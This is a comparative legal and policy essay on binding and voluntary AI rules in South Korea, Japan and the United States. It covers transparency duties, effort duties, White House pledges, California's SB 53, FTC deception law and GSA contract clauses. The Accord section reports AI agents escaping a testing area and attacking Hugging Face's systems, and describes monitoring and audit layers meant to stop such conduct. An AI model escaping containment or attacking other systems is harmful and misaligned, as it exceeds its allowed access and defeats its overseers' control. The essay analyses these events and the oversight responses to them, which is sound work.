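Article 28 lets companies choose whether to set up an ethics committee, but a company that sets one up must include an outsider and may not choose members of only one sex.

Article 35 is listed among the duties on companies, but it works more like the ethics principles. Park notes that a company that makes no effort faces neither an order nor a fine. The article's one practical consequence is that state bodies buying high-impact AI must give priority consideration to products that have gone through an assessment, which gives companies that sell to ministries a reason to do one.

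The law firm Cooley lists the breaches that lead to a fine: not telling users about AI, not appointing a representative, and disobeying an order or refusing an inspection. A company that leaves the label off an AI-generated video is therefore not fined at first. Venture Square's *The Basic AI Act* explains that the ministry can investigate under Article 40 and order the company to correct the breach, and that the company may then be fined under Article 43 if it fails to comply.

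The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. The EU's maximum for a similar breach by a large company is hundreds of times higher. The ministry can also order a company to suspend a service, which would cost a large developer far more than the fine. But the penalty for disobeying that order has the same 30 million won maximum, so the order works mainly because companies want to avoid open conflict with their regulator.

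### Transparency as an ethics principle

South Korea published its first national AI ethics standards in December 2020. The standards set out three principles and ten requirements, including transparency, and self-checklists followed in 2023, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*.

The ministry began revising the standards in December 2025. Money Today's *Government finalizes AI ethics principles* reports that generative AI had raised new issues by then, such as worker surveillance and the use of AI in hiring. The ministry released a first draft in May 2026, as Financial News' *AI Ethics Announcement* (2026) recounts, and held a public forum on 14 August. It collected 153 opinions from industry, civil society, academics and the public. A meeting of ministers approved the final text, and the ministry announced it on 24 August.

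The South Korean government's *대한민국 인공지능 윤리원칙* (Republic of Korea AI Ethics Principles, 2026) sets out three values: human dignity, the common good of society and the sustainability of humanity. Seven principles fall under these values: human-centredness, privacy, fairness and inclusiveness, accountability, safety, reliability and transparency. The introduction cites Article 27 of the Act as the principles' legal basis but describes them as voluntary norms without legal force.

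Under the transparency principle, "AI actors" give stakeholders the information they need in an easily understood form, including that AI was used, to what extent, and with what limits. They also make efforts to share and understand the criteria behind an AI's decisions and its level of risk. "AI actors" covers providers, users, public bodies and civil society, so the principle applies to both OpenAI and a student who writes an essay with ChatGPT.

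A more specific annex says providers should tell users, and the people a decision affects, that AI played a part in it. If the decision seriously affects someone's rights, the provider should give that person the main reasons and a way to ask for an explanation. Providers should also disclose the source of copyrighted works they use in training. A regulator could check whether providers do most of this, but the annex begins by ruling out any reading that would add new duties.

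The verbs in the two texts do not reliably indicate their legal force. The reliability principle is not binding, yet under it AI actors "must" keep an AI's performance stable and consistent, whereas Article 35 is part of a statute and calls only for an effort.

In the Korea Times article *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity*, Choi Kyoung-jin, who directs an AI policy centre at Gachon University, said of the principles that "there are no sanctions for not following them" and that they would matter only if industries turned them into concrete practices. An industry official saw little practical impact and described the principles as things that companies "obviously need to do anyway".

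At the August forum, however, an AI safety lead at Kakao, which runs South Korea's dominant messaging app, worried that a line about disclosing training data could influence later legislation, since lawmakers had not yet settled that question. The final text keeps the line, but only in the annex. Money Today's *Draft of AI Ethics Principles Released* reports that officials at the forum also disagreed about what the principles were for. One spoke of standards that everybody should agree on before laws are made, while another argued that no further regulation would be needed if companies followed the principles properly. If the first official is right, Kakao's worry makes sense, because the principles would be a starting point for later laws.

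### Transparency as a legal duty

The National Assembly passed Article 31 twenty months before the 2026 principles, so the article does not come from them. Park traces the Act's regulatory design to the EU's AI Act. The Korean statute came first and authorised the declaration, whereas in the EU the list of requirements in the 2019 guidelines preceded the law.

| | Ethics principle on transparency | Article 31 |
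|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Everyone involved with AI, including its users | "AI business operators", companies that develop AI or provide products and services that use it |
| Who receives the information | All stakeholders, including people an AI decision affects | Users of the product or service |
| When | Whenever AI is used | When the product uses generative or high-impact AI |
| What they must disclose | Use of AI, extent, limits, decision criteria, risks | That the product runs on AI, and that its output is AI-generated |
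| Form | Easy to understand | Advance notice, plus a label; realistic fake sound, images and video need a notice that users can clearly recognise |

The statute covers much less information, but it is far more exact about who must provide it. Under its enforcement decree and guidelines, a company can give the advance notice in its terms of use, on the packaging or on screen. A chatbot's logo is enough to label answers that people read inside the service. Once users can download or share the output, the company must add either a visible or audible mark, or a machine-readable mark accompanied by at least one visible or audible notice. For deepfakes, the mark must be one that people can perceive.

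The ministry's reading of "user" limits the protection considerably. Park gives the example of a developer that builds a hiring tool, a start-up that resells it, an employer that buys it, and a job applicant. Under the ministry's guidelines, the developer and the start-up are AI business operators, and the user they have to inform is the employer, who presumably already knew the tool used AI. The applicant is an "affected person" with no right to a notice under Article 31, although under the unenforceable ethics principles the applicant should be told.

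Park thinks a court could well disagree with the guidelines, which do not bind judges, because "AI use business operator" more naturally describes the employer. The employer would then have duties of its own. Park also objects that the Act does not cover ordinary people who use AI tools, although they make most deepfakes, and that anyone can crop a visible mark out of an image.

### How far the Korean duties reach

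Regulators have also narrowed the duties on high-impact AI. In the translation accompanying CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), Article 2 covers AI used for purposes such as medical devices, hiring, loans and school assessment, if it may significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights. The ministry's guideline limits hiring tools to fully automated ones, so a tool that ranks applicants for a human recruiter would usually not count as high-impact. The ministry said that few current uses qualify, apart from self-driving cars that need no driver in most conditions.

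The safety duties in Article 32 apply to even fewer developers. They cover only systems that were trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, use state-of-the-art technology and pose a risk of broad harm. When Park wrote, no Korean model had reached the computing threshold.

The ministry is also deferring most investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious harm such as loss of life or human rights violations, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Companies had asked for more time. In a December 2025 survey of 101 Korean AI start-ups, 98% did not feel ready to comply. Lee (2026), in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, accepts that the Act burdens small firms but argues for phased enforcement with higher penalties, because the current maximum means little to medium-sized and large companies.

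A presidential council has told the ministry to prepare amendments, so the duties may change before the ministry has fined many companies. For now, the two halves of the Act differ less in practice than in their wording. Large companies still have a reason to obey the labelling rules, because the ministry or a competitor can easily spot a missing label.

### Japan's duty to cooperate

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and it was fully in force by September. Its basic principles recognise that misuse of AI can assist crime, leak personal data or infringe copyright. They call for measures to ensure transparency but do not specify who must disclose what.

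Under Article 7, companies that develop or provide AI products or use AI in their business must try to actively use AI to become more efficient and create new industries. They must also cooperate with the measures that national and local governments take under the Act. Citizens only have to try to cooperate, so the drafters evidently wanted a firmer duty for companies.

The Act sets no penalty for a company that refuses to cooperate. The government can study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and then give the companies guidance and advice. It must also write guidelines in line with international norms. Park classes the Act as a "soft law" approach that relies on government guidance and cooperation instead of regulation and penalties. AI companies still face the usual penalties under other laws, such as those on copyright, personal data and crime.

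The duty is also very vague, because its content depends on whatever measures the government adopts. It may still influence companies. Japanese ministries have long relied on administrative guidance, meaning requests without legal force, and companies often comply because they need the ministry's goodwill on other matters. Article 7 lets officials cite a statute when making such requests. This probably influences Japanese companies with many ties to the government more than foreign developers with few.

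### How a duty to make efforts became a prohibition

Japan has long had statutory duties without penalties. Many of its laws require companies to "make efforts" towards a goal. The best-known example is the Equal Employment Opportunity Act of 1985, which required employers to make efforts to treat women and men equally in recruitment, hiring, job assignment and promotion. The Act prohibited discrimination outright in retirement and dismissal, and in some training and benefits.

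This division partly followed the case law. From 1966 Japanese judges used the Civil Code's rule on public order to strike down company policies that made women leave when they married. In 1981 the Supreme Court rejected Nissan's lower retirement age for women. Women had much less success in court over hiring and promotion, where employers strongly opposed a ban. But the government needed a law to ratify the UN convention on discrimination against women, the treaty that India's Supreme Court later used in *Vishaka*. The duty to make efforts was the compromise, and Japan ratified the convention within weeks of passing the law.

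Many large companies then divided their recruits into a career track and a clerical track and put nearly all the women in the clerical one. A woman's complaint could go to mediation only if her employer agreed, and in more than a decade just one did.

In 1997 the Diet replaced the duty to make efforts with a prohibition, effective from April 1999. Either side could now start mediation alone, and the labour minister could publish the names of employers who ignored official recommendations. The amendment set no fine for discrimination, so its main effect was on what a court could do. Women sued Nomura Securities over a system that had put men and women on separate tracks. The Tokyo District Court held in 2002 that the company's unchanged practice had been lawful while the Act required only efforts, and unlawful from 1 April 1999.

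Scholars give different accounts of why Japan legislated this way. Frank Upham's *Law and Social Change in Postwar Japan* (1987) describes the 1985 Act as an attempt by officials to take the issue away from the courts, where women had been winning, and to control the pace of change themselves. A 2004 essay by the labour lawyer Takashi Araki describes duties to make efforts more favourably, as a Japanese form of soft law. A ministry can use such a duty to introduce a norm employers are not ready to accept, spread it through guidance, and have it made compulsory later.

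Both accounts fit the 1985 Act, but neither fully explains the 1997 amendment, which was also a compromise. The Diet lifted the limits on women's overtime and night work at the same time, because employers had long argued that they could not treat women equally while those limits applied. The convention also kept some pressure on Japan, which had to report regularly to the UN committee that monitors compliance.

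### Did other effort duties harden?

The rules on retirement age support Araki's account. In 1986 employers acquired a duty to make efforts to set the age at 60 or above. Most companies had done so by 1994, when the Diet made 60 the legal minimum, with effect from 1998. Resistance was low because most employers already complied.

A newer duty, in force since April 2021, still only requires employers to make efforts to offer older workers employment or other work until 70. The labour ministry's 2024 survey found that 31.9% of companies had arrangements for this, while 99.9% complied with the compulsory rule on employment until 65. A duty to make efforts seems able to influence a large minority of companies, though some of them might have kept older workers anyway because of labour shortages.

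Paid leave is a clear case of a duty that stayed soft. Under a provision added to the Labour Standards Act in 1987, employers must refrain from cutting the pay of workers who take leave, or treating them worse in other ways. In 1993 the Supreme Court read this as a mere duty to make efforts and allowed a taxi company to withhold attendance bonuses from drivers who had taken leave. The Diet then left the provision unchanged for more than 30 years. In 2018 it dealt with the low use of leave in another way, by requiring employers, on pain of a fine, to make sure that staff take at least five days a year.

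The paid leave provision was worded more firmly than the equal opportunity duty, yet the equal opportunity duty was the one that hardened. These examples cannot show how often duties harden, because there are only a few of them and scholars write more about duties that became law than about those that did not.

Unlike Japan's AI Promotion Act, the 1985 Act named specific conduct, equal treatment in hiring and promotion, so the Diet could later prohibit unequal treatment. Article 7 of the AI Promotion Act already contains the word "must", but the only conduct it names is cooperation. If lawmakers added a fine for failing to cooperate, companies would not know what they had to do to avoid it. South Korea's Article 35 would be much easier to make mandatory. If lawmakers deleted the words "endeavor to", companies would have to assess the effect of high-impact AI on fundamental rights before selling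 it.

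## The United States: company pledges made at the White House

The United States has no general federal statute on AI, not even one without penalties, as Japan has. Presidents of both parties have instead asked the leading developers to sign pledges, Joe Biden in July 2023 and Donald Trump in September 2026. Unlike most value declarations, a pledge is clearly the company's own promise, but it has no legal force of its own. Some states have written similar promises into statutes, and general laws against deceiving customers and investors may cover others.

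### Eight promises in July 2023

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, the seven companies that Crowell & Moring's *Private Sector Helps Lead the Way* (2023) lists. Eight more, including Nvidia and IBM, joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. There were eight commitments, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) sets out under the headings of safety, security and trust:

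1. Test models, with both internal and outside testers, for misuse and for risks to society and national security.
2. Share information about risks with other companies and governments.
3. Protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run it.
4. Encourage outsiders to find and report flaws.
5. Help users recognise AI-generated sound and images.
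6. Publish what each model can and cannot do, and which uses suit it.
7. Prioritise research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy.
8. Build AI that helps with society's greatest problems.

According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), commitments that mention particular models apply only to models more powerful overall than those then on the market, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. The pledge of outside testing therefore did not cover a new model that only matched GPT-4. O'Brien and Miller noted at the time that the companies had promised some third-party oversight without naming who would audit them or hold them to account.

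The drafters expected law to follow. The companies intended to keep their promises "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The administration announced in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* that it was preparing an executive order and would pursue bipartisan legislation.

Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry. Developers of any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations had to report their safety test results and how they protected the model's weights. This turned parts of the first and third promises into a reporting duty, though the order did not require any particular test result.

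Congress passed no law to replace the order, and Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The reporting duty had lasted less than fifteen months. Citizen Digital's *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* describes Biden's approach as already light-touch because it relied heavily on voluntary commitments. The revocation did not cancel the pledges, because the companies had made them themselves and no regulation had replaced them, but it removed the only federal duty that backed them.

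### How well the companies kept them

Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani measured compliance in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and scored all 16 signatories on what each had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero, so the other five averaged about 54%.

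Scoring companies on what they disclose publicly can't distinguish a company that broke its promise from one that kept it without saying so. This matters most for the pledge to protect model weights, because a company has good reasons not to describe its defences in detail. The scores are better evidence about the transparency pledges, which are promises to disclose. The scores also don't show that the pledges caused the good behaviour. OpenAI, for example, published a long report on GPT-4's risks in March 2023, four months before it made its White House pledges.

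Even with these limits, the study shows the main weakness of the 2023 pledges. Outsiders could not tell whether a company had kept its promise to protect its unreleased model weights, and the companies that scored zero faced no consequence.

### What came back as state law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, dealt with part of this problem. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's order, and puts the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

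A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. It must also cover how the company secures unreleased weights and uses outside evaluators. With each new frontier model, the company must publish a report that summarises its risk assessments.

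The Act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about whether a large developer is following its framework. Statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. Suppose a framework promises that outside experts will test every new model for help with biological weapons. If the company releases a model without those tests, it violates the Act by breaking its own framework. If its report also claims that the tests took place, it has made a false statement as well. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as a large developer.

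New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was stricter when the legislature passed it in June 2025. That version would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Before signing it that December, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban, cut the penalties and brought the text close to California's law.

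| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty on large developers | Publish and follow a safety framework | Much the same |
| Reporting serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 72 hours |
| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services |
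| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Four of the eight White House promises have clear counterparts in California's SB 53: testing models, sharing information about risks, protecting model weights and reporting publicly. The promise to mark AI content went into a separate California law. The last two, on research and on society's greatest problems, did not become legal duties, probably because a prosecutor could not determine when a company had done too little.

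The idea behind SB 53, that a developer should publish a safety framework, came less from the 2023 pledges than from the companies' own policies and a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies promised to publish one. California's legislators noted in the Act's findings that leading developers already did this voluntarily, but not all of them consistently. The legislature had first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care against critical harms, but Newsom vetoed it in 2024. SB 53 mostly required companies to do what they had already promised, which made it easier to pass.

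This design gives a company some reason to promise less, because the attorney general can enforce little in a vague framework. Companies might similarly weaken their internal rules if courts treated those rules as their standard of care. SB 53 limits the problem by listing the subjects a framework must cover, but the company still chooses its own thresholds.

Private plaintiffs cannot claim penalties under SB 53, but they have used it in a class action against OpenAI over a hack of the AI company Hugging Face, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The suit relies on California's computer fraud law and cites SB 53 to argue that OpenAI can't excuse itself by pointing out that its models acted autonomously.

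### The Accord of September 2026

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's bots escaped from a testing area and attacked Hugging Face's systems (The News International, *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*, 2026). Anthropic and Meta reported incidents of their own. The attack on Hugging Face was one reason for the second White House pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of the leading companies signed at a meeting on 29 September. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI in general.

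The text is a single page titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the six companies' signatories: Sundar Pichai (Google), Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Greg Brockman (OpenAI), Elon Musk (xAI) and Jensen Huang (Nvidia). Later White House statements list SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, in place of xAI. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed in 2023, did not sign this time.

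Each company promised to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) and make sure that they don't hack other systems. An internal team would check that this monitoring works, and an independent external auditor would check it again. An independent committee of the board would receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

The companies that made the 2023 pledge assumed that regulation would arrive and replace it, but the 2026 agreement leaves open whether it will. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes the passage, in which the signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, and commit to the steps whether or not the law requires them. When reporters asked Trump whether the agreement was binding, he called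 it "morally" binding.

The Accord had no dates until 3 December 2026, when the companies met the government's AI task force and agreed on some. Stan (2026) gives the dates in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, and The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House's wording.

| Layer | What now has a date | What stays open |
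|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | How strict the minimum must be |
| Internal team | Form it by 31 December 2026 | How independent it must be of the people who build the models |
| External auditor | Hire one by 31 December 2026 | Who qualifies, what access they get, when they must finish, and whether the public sees the results |
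| Board committee | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance | Whether the meeting has to happen at all |

The dated items, such as hiring an auditor by December 31, are easy to check, but they are also the easiest to do. A company could meet every date that applies to the audit even if its auditor started work in January with little access and no deadline.

The Accord provides no penalty for a company that misses a date. The task force has used tougher language elsewhere. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October the task force told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The government buys from these companies and can investigate them, so it has ways to back up the warning, but companies can't know in advance which failures would bring a response.

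### Is self-regulation enough?

Trump's case for the Accord is that outsiders would struggle to regulate such complex models. "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models," he told reporters, as quoted by Duball. This argument is awkward for the Accord, because its third layer depends on an outside auditor getting into the models. A better argument is that Congress has not agreed on an alternative. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technical progress and the difficulty of reaching consensus had "rendered obsolete" the legislative ideas of an earlier House task force.

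In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) regards the document as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation but finds that it leaves questions unanswered. Among the signatories, Huang argued that safety and innovation do not conflict, and Zuckerberg called the pledge "a start". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei also called it only a start, while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

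Critics object mainly to who does the checking. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, welcomed the auditors but wants them to report to a federal agency rather than the company's leaders. A company that hires and pays its own auditor can also replace one that is too demanding. Listed companies choose their financial auditors too, but a federal regulator inspects those auditors and the law prescribes what they must examine, neither of which is true under the Accord.

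Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) under Biden, compares the Accord to the offers social media companies made a decade ago to police themselves. In ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026), she calls it "an enormous mistake to repeat that playbook" and wants Congress to legislate. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers will reduce the risks.

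Sacks replied that "security laws" would punish companies that neglect safety, a phrase that could refer to computer security or to securities. Safety advocates answered that such laws apply only after the damage is done. This is mostly right about liability for accidents but less true of laws against deception, which can apply to a false safety claim before anyone has been hurt.

### When a broken promise becomes deception

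Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under a policy statement that the FTC issued in 1983, the agency has to prove three things:

- The company made a claim, left something out or did something that was likely to mislead.
- Consumers who were acting reasonably would have been misled.
- The point was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what consumers chose or did.

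The FTC does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive or that anybody lost money.

The strongest case would involve a false statement of fact, such as a company announcing in January 2027 that an independent auditor was checking its models when it had hired nobody. Failing to hire an auditor by the deadline is harder to treat as deception, because a company can break a promise it meant to keep. The FTC could argue that a company continues to mislead customers for as long as it advertises a commitment it has abandoned. It has used much the same argument for years against companies that ignored their own privacy policies. Pledges of "robust" controls and an "aim" to hold a meeting would give the FTC very little basis for a case.

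To show that the pledges were material, an FTC lawyer could quote the signatories' statement that the four layers would give customers and the public confidence in the technology. The lawyer could use it as evidence that the companies expected the promises to influence customers, even though few people choose a chatbot because of a White House pledge.

The FTC has enforced voluntary schemes in this way before. From 2000, American companies could certify that they followed European privacy principles under Safe Harbor, and later under its successor, Privacy Shield. The FTC brought dozens of cases against companies that falsely claimed to take part. Both schemes required each company to certify publicly that it complied, which gave the agency a clear statement to test. The Accord requires no certification, although the companies' announcements about auditors may serve a similar purpose.

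For a first deception under Section 5, the FTC usually obtains an order telling the company to stop, and it can seek heavy fines only if the company breaks that order. Facebook accepted such an order over its privacy promises in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. Private citizens can't sue under Section 5, but many states have similar laws that let consumers or the state attorney general sue.

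Investors have a separate claim under securities law. A shareholder who sues for fraud under Rule 10b-5 must prove that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement about something material, that the shareholder relied on it, and that the deception caused the shareholder's loss. If a company said that its auditor had full access, and its shares fell when investors learned that the auditor had none, a shareholder might be able to prove all of this. Claims based on general statements such as "we take safety seriously" rarely succeed, because courts treat such statements as things every company says.

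The standard is stricter for a prospectus, the document a company publishes when it sells shares to the public. Investors can recover from the company for a material falsehood there without proving that anyone meant to mislead them. Anthropic's prospectus, which Reuters reported on the day before the Accord, warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted by Basu). Such warnings protect a company because investors can't easily complain about a risk it disclosed. Securities law therefore pushes developers to disclose risks but does not require them to reduce those risks.

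Whether the FTC would bring a case over the Accord is uncertain. Duball points out that Trump left out the FTC when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI. Yet in the same week the agency confirmed a broad investigation of AI companies for possible deception and harm to consumers. Its chairman also helps lead the task force that negotiated the December dates (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The agency therefore knows in detail what the companies promised, but its chairman has a stake in the Accord looking successful. Khan is sceptical of the investigation because, she says, the chairman has openly accepted that the president decides what the agency does.

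### Deception law and altered outputs

The administration also wants to use Section 5 against state regulation. In December 2025, Trump ordered the FTC to issue a policy statement explaining when the federal ban on deception overrides state laws that require developers to alter the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The FTC's proposed 2026 policy statement follows from that order.

The theory is that users expect a model to give its most accurate answer. If a state makes the developer change that answer, for example to even out results between racial groups, and users don't know, the developer has misled them. On this theory, a developer can't obey both the state law and the federal law against deception, so the federal law prevails. The order gave Colorado's original ban on algorithmic discrimination as its example, and Colorado has since replaced that law.

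The claim that a developer can't obey both the FTC Act and the state law is weak. The developer could adjust the output and tell users so, and then nobody would be deceived. A model's unaltered output is also hard to define, since developers train every commercial chatbot to prefer some answers over others. And a policy statement doesn't bind the courts, which would decide for themselves whether the FTC Act displaces a state law. The statement would be soft law about the meaning of a binding statute, and its main effect might be to make states and developers cautious before any judge had ruled.

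The theory hardly applies to SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because these laws require companies to publish and follow safety plans and don't prescribe what a model should answer. It could matter more to a developer that advertises its model as neutral when the model gives slanted answers. The federal government has also set neutrality principles for the AI it buys.

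## The United States: political neutrality principles as contract terms

In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, whose developers followed two "Unbiased AI Principles". The 2026 Accord has no penalty, but agencies would enforce these principles by writing them into contracts. A seller that broke its contract could lose it and have to pay for the model's removal.

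The Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) reproduces Executive Order 14319. The order's first principle, truth-seeking, requires LLMs to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity," and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires LLMs to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate answers "in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

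Both principles describe how models and developers should behave, but the order instructs only agency heads, so it does not bind developers directly. It also creates no new right enforceable in court, so someone who gets a slanted answer from a federal chatbot cannot sue under it. A developer's duty begins when the developer, or a company that resells its model, signs a contract.

### What a seller must supply

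The order gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, 120 days to tell agencies how to apply the principles. Its director issued the guidance three weeks late, on 11 December 2025. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) repeated both principles but dropped the words "such as DEI". Agencies had to include terms on the principles in every new LLM purchase and update their buying policies by 11 March 2026. They should also add the terms to existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before extending them.

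Agencies must ask every seller for four things:

- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which typically summarises training, known risks and test scores
- guidance for users, such as tutorials
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles, which can be a general inbox

Large developers already publish most of this, so meeting the minimum takes them little extra work. An agency that wants more can ask for the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives), the types of output that filters block, and the results of the seller's own bias tests. It can also ask about changes made to comply with non-federal rules, such as the EU's AI Act or a state law. The guidance discourages agencies from demanding model weights. It exempts national security systems, models under a free open-source licence, and AI that a contractor uses only incidentally.

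Friedler's *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025) describes earlier budget office memos as "intermediate instruments" that turn high-level principles into procedures. The December guidance fits that description, but its procedure is mostly a request for documents, and none of the four required items would establish that a model is neutral. Hickok (2026) objects that sellers evaluate themselves and that existing contracts get little scrutiny.

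### How the contract clause changed in 2026

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs contracts through which other agencies buy, so its standard clauses apply to many sellers. It published a draft AI clause in March 2026, a second draft in June and a final version at the end of September.

| Text | Rule on ideology | Effort required of the seller | Consequence of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
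| Executive order, July 2025 | No "ideological dogmas such as DEI"; judgments the user can see are allowed | Contracts must require compliance | Termination after time to fix the fault; seller pays decommissioning costs |
| GSA draft, March 2026 | Names DEI; no exception for judgments the user can see | "Commercial efforts to ensure" compliance | Suspension; on termination, seller pays reasonable decommissioning costs, with no cap |
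| GSA draft, June 2026 | DEI gone; lists ways of introducing bias, such as training data and system prompts | "Ensure" compliance | Much the same, with a cap set by the contracting officer |
| GSA final clause, October 2026 | Ban on ideological judgments gone; accuracy and objectivity remain | "Reasonable efforts" | Suspension at any time; decommissioning costs capped at 25% of the order |

GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the March draft, was stricter than the president's order in one respect, as it omitted the exception for judgments that users request or can see. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026) notes that the June draft was tougher than the March draft only on neutrality.

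Sellers objected to GSA's June draft, which drew more than 75 comments. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that a contractors' coalition argued that companies that only supply someone else's model "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality". Palantir made a similar point about its own platform, and Nvidia argued that publishers of open models would have to meet obligations to a government they had no dealings with. The software industry group BSA asked GSA to require only commercially reasonable efforts and to use widely available tests instead of undisclosed government ones.

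GSA conceded much of this. The final clause, quoted in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), requires sellers to use "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure the LLM" to answer factual questions and to prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. It became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October 2026. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, the clause overrides a seller's conflicting terms of service and extends to subcontractors that develop or run the model. A seller must report a material violation within 72 hours.

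The neutrality principle has not disappeared entirely, because sellers must still provide, on request, documents and testing methods tied to the "unbiased AI principles". GSA deleted the list of those principles, so a seller would have to look them up in the executive order. Under the order, agency heads must also require that models comply with both principles, and a clause requiring reasonable efforts at accuracy arguably falls short of that.

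### Who judges a breach, and who pays

The contracting officer, who manages the contract for the agency, decides first. The final clause lets the government run automated tests for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content, and other factors determined by the Government". Under the June draft, GSA could keep its tests secret unless it cited biased AI as the reason for acting against a seller.

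The government can suspend use of a model at any time, so an official who dislikes its answers can stop using it without proving a breach. Ending the contract for cause is harder. The order gives the seller a reasonable period to fix the fault, and the budget office reserves termination for sellers that refuse to fix it. If the contract is terminated, the seller can appeal to a contract appeals board or the Court of Federal Claims, where the government has to justify its decision.

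If the termination stands, the seller owes decommissioning costs, the expense of taking the model out of use. Suppose an agency placed a $4 million order for a chatbot and spends $1.5 million removing it. The seller pays $1 million (25% of the order), and the agency pays the other $500,000. Under the March draft, the seller could have owed the full $1.5 million.

The guidance also tells agencies to label the relevant requirements as material to payment. This could expose contractors to liability under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from a contractor that knowingly makes a false claim for payment. Whistleblowers can also sue on the government's behalf. Courts treat the agency's label as relevant evidence of materiality but are not bound by it. A seller that invented its bias test results would be at risk, but one that honestly disclosed poor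 results probably would not.

Will's October reports on the final clause mention no terminated contracts or lawsuits. By early December the clause had been mandatory for less than seven weeks, and sellers get time to correct a fault, so a termination for cause by then would be surprising.

### Could an agency prove that an answer is not neutral?

A federal employee might ask two chatbots, "Why do women in the United States earn less than men?" One might answer that most of the gap is associated with differences in occupation, working hours and time away from work after having children, and that economists disagree about how much of the rest is due to discrimination. The other might answer that employers' bias, some of it unconscious, and expectations about who looks after children push women towards lower-paid jobs and shorter hours, so comparing men and women in the same job hides part of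 the problem.

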